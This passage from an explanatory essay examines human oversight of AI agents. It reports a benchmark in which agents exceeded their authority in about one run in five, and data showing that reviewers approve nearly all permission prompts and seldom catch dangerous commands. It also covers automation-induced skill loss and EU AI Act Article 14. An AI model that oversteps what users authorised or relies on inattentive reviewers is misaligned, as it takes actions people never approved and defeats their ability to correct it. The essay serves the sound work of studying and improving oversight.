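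Each task has an instruction, criteria for completing it and a list of actions the user hasn't authorised. In one, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. This permits the agent to read the forum but not to post there from the user's account. The test environment doesn't block unauthorised actions, but the agent can always finish the task without them. A simulated user answers the agent's questions but doesn't volunteer the limits.

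The researchers ran all 286 tasks with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs. Another model judged the records, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with 97% of its decisions about authority. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one set-up of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one set-up of GLM 5.3.

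Zhang and colleagues read too much into their figure when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to go beyond what the user authorised in one of them. They built the tasks from situations in which agents had already overstepped, so the rate in everyday use could be much lower. On the other hand, the judge looked only for the actions listed for each task and could have missed others, and most tasks were much shorter than a long unsupervised job.

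The comparisons within the study are more useful to a supervisor than the overall rate:

| Comparison | Runs in which agents exceeded their authority |
|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% or 19.1% |
| Forbidden action directly harmful or not | 17.9% or 20.8% |
| Malicious instruction or ordinary pressure | 17.6% or 23.5% |
| Agent asked the user before finishing or didn't | 14.0% or 21.6% |

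More reasoning made almost no difference overall. The difference between harmful and harmless actions could be due to chance, but it suggests that agents don't overstep only when it matters little. Ordinary pressures caused more trouble than planted attacks, so defending against attackers would leave much of the problem unsolved. Agents also exceeded their authority in 19.1% of the runs they completed, so a completed task is not evidence that the agent stayed within its authority.

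Agents that asked first overstepped less often, even after the researchers adjusted for the model, the agent program, the reasoning effort and the type of task. This association doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, because an agent may be more likely to ask when the limits are easier to notice. Agents asked in only 31.8% of runs. More questions might help, but only if the person answering them pays attention.

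### What people approve

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise the company's coding agent, Claude Code. During the period studied, the agent asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

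Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.) Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving every step and intervene when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the higher rate doesn't prove that they pay closer attention, because users who approve actions automatically have to interrupt the agent to stop a bad action that they could otherwise have refused. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

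People who do review each request rarely refuse. By August, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate could be correct if nearly all the commands were safe, so the company also tested how people respond to a dangerous one. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

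An automated monitor blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers had caught six of the 116 it allowed, so a person who rereads the same prompts after this monitor would add very little.

One limit of the experiment is that the testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, and people may take more care with their own files. But the fall during a session is hard to explain by low stakes alone, since the stakes were the same at the start. Another limit is that Anthropic published the results to support making the monitor the default in place of individual approvals. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

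### Skills that fade with disuse

This problem is much older than language models. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, including emergencies. Operators who seldom run the plant by hand gradually lose the ability to do so, yet when the automation fails they have to take over an unusual situation with little idea of what has been happening. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in operator training.

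*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this argument to AI agents and summarises it as "oversight degrades the overseer". A programmer who delegates coding gets less practice at noticing bad code, and a beginner may never learn to recognise it. Developers also take shortcuts when they review an agent's work, such as assuming that it will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests, and the proxy fly would have passed such a review.

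Mitchell and colleagues also warn that poor supervision could make later agents harder to supervise, though they don't demonstrate this in a deployed agent. Developers often train models on people's approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next reviewer even less likely to look closely.

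Their evidence for lasting harm is weaker than their evidence for inattention. It comes from other kinds of automation, users' own reports, and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of it measures how well people supervise agents after a year of doing so. Anthropic's testers got worse within a single session, which suggests fatigue or habit rather than a loss of skill. The distinction matters because a break may restore someone's attention, but a biologist who has forgotten how to analyse fly movement needs to practise without the agent.

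Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks permission to act in the middle of a plan already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. The first point is stronger because it identifies a difference in the task. The second is a forecast, and Anthropic's data on interruptions suggest that users do at least change how they supervise.

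Inattention can also go unnoticed for a long time if an organisation counts only incidents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers may become overloaded well before a failure gets past them.

### Fewer checks in better places

A person can stay involved without approving every action. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and its own figures partly support this. Users who approved 97% of individual actions rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented. A plan is better to review than a single command because a person can compare it with what they wanted, whereas a command may make sense only in context. However, people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous one. The agent may also depart from the plan once it starts.

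Irreversible actions are another natural place for a check. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If only those needed a person's approval, the person would get about eight requests per 1,000 actions. The approval rules for self-written skills use this idea, which depends on software that can correctly identify the eight. Claude classified the actions in Anthropic's sample, and the company couldn't always tell whether an action had real effects. A check on irreversible actions would also have missed the proxy fly, because a wrong average can be corrected until someone publishes it.

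Mitchell and colleagues suggest other ways to use a reviewer's attention. An agent can finish a logical unit of work and present its changes together, so the reviewer sees how they relate. Reviewers can write down their own answer before they see the agent's, which makes them less likely to be swayed by it. Organisations can rotate staff between tasks, enforce breaks and regularly have staff do the work without AI.

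An organisation can also plant known errors, called canaries, to check whether its reviewers are still reading. Even two would be informative. A reviewer who catches 90% of dangerous commands would miss both 1% of the time, while one who catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, would miss both 75% of the time. Such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers could misuse the results.

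When there are fewer checks, each one matters more. Someone who reviews a plan and then leaves the agent to work needs a way to know when it departs from the plan and a way to stop it. Yue had arranged one well-placed check before any deletion, but no software enforced it.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

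- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a system produces
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Article 26 also requires organisations using a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Passi and Singh similarly recommend that organisations decide in advance who can halt an agent, revoke its access or demand a rerun, because otherwise users may take the blame for failures they could not have prevented.

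These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, Article 14 will not cover many agents. A personal email assistant or a coding agent that analyses fly videos would not normally count as high-risk, but either might if a company used it to rank job applicants.

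A stop button is the easiest requirement for providers to meet, even if nobody understands the routine it stops. The button has to work through ordinary software or hardware outside the model, unlike Yue's messages. Providers need to think more carefully about the "safe state", because an agent that has moved half of a company's payroll data to a new system may need to finish or undo the transfer before stopping. People can override and reverse the agent's actions where the software keeps backups, but they can't recall a rejection letter that the agent has already sent.

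A routine is harder to observe when it is as fast as a robot's movements or leaves records as long as those of the five cooperating agents. Article 14 allows for such differences by requiring proportionate measures, but Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind barely address whether a person can realistically meet them at each decision.

Knowledge is the hardest condition to meet for a learned routine. Article 14 requires an understanding of relevant capacities and limitations, which need not mean understanding every weight in a network, so a provider could rely largely on test results. But test results can be misleading, as Yue's were with the small inbox. A supervisor can learn from a benchmark that an agent sometimes oversteps, but not when it will do so next. Awareness of automation bias may not help much either. Anthropic's testers knew that someone was evaluating them,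 and most still approved the dangerous command. Organisations could use canaries to measure how many errors their overseers catch, but Article 14 doesn't explicitly require this.
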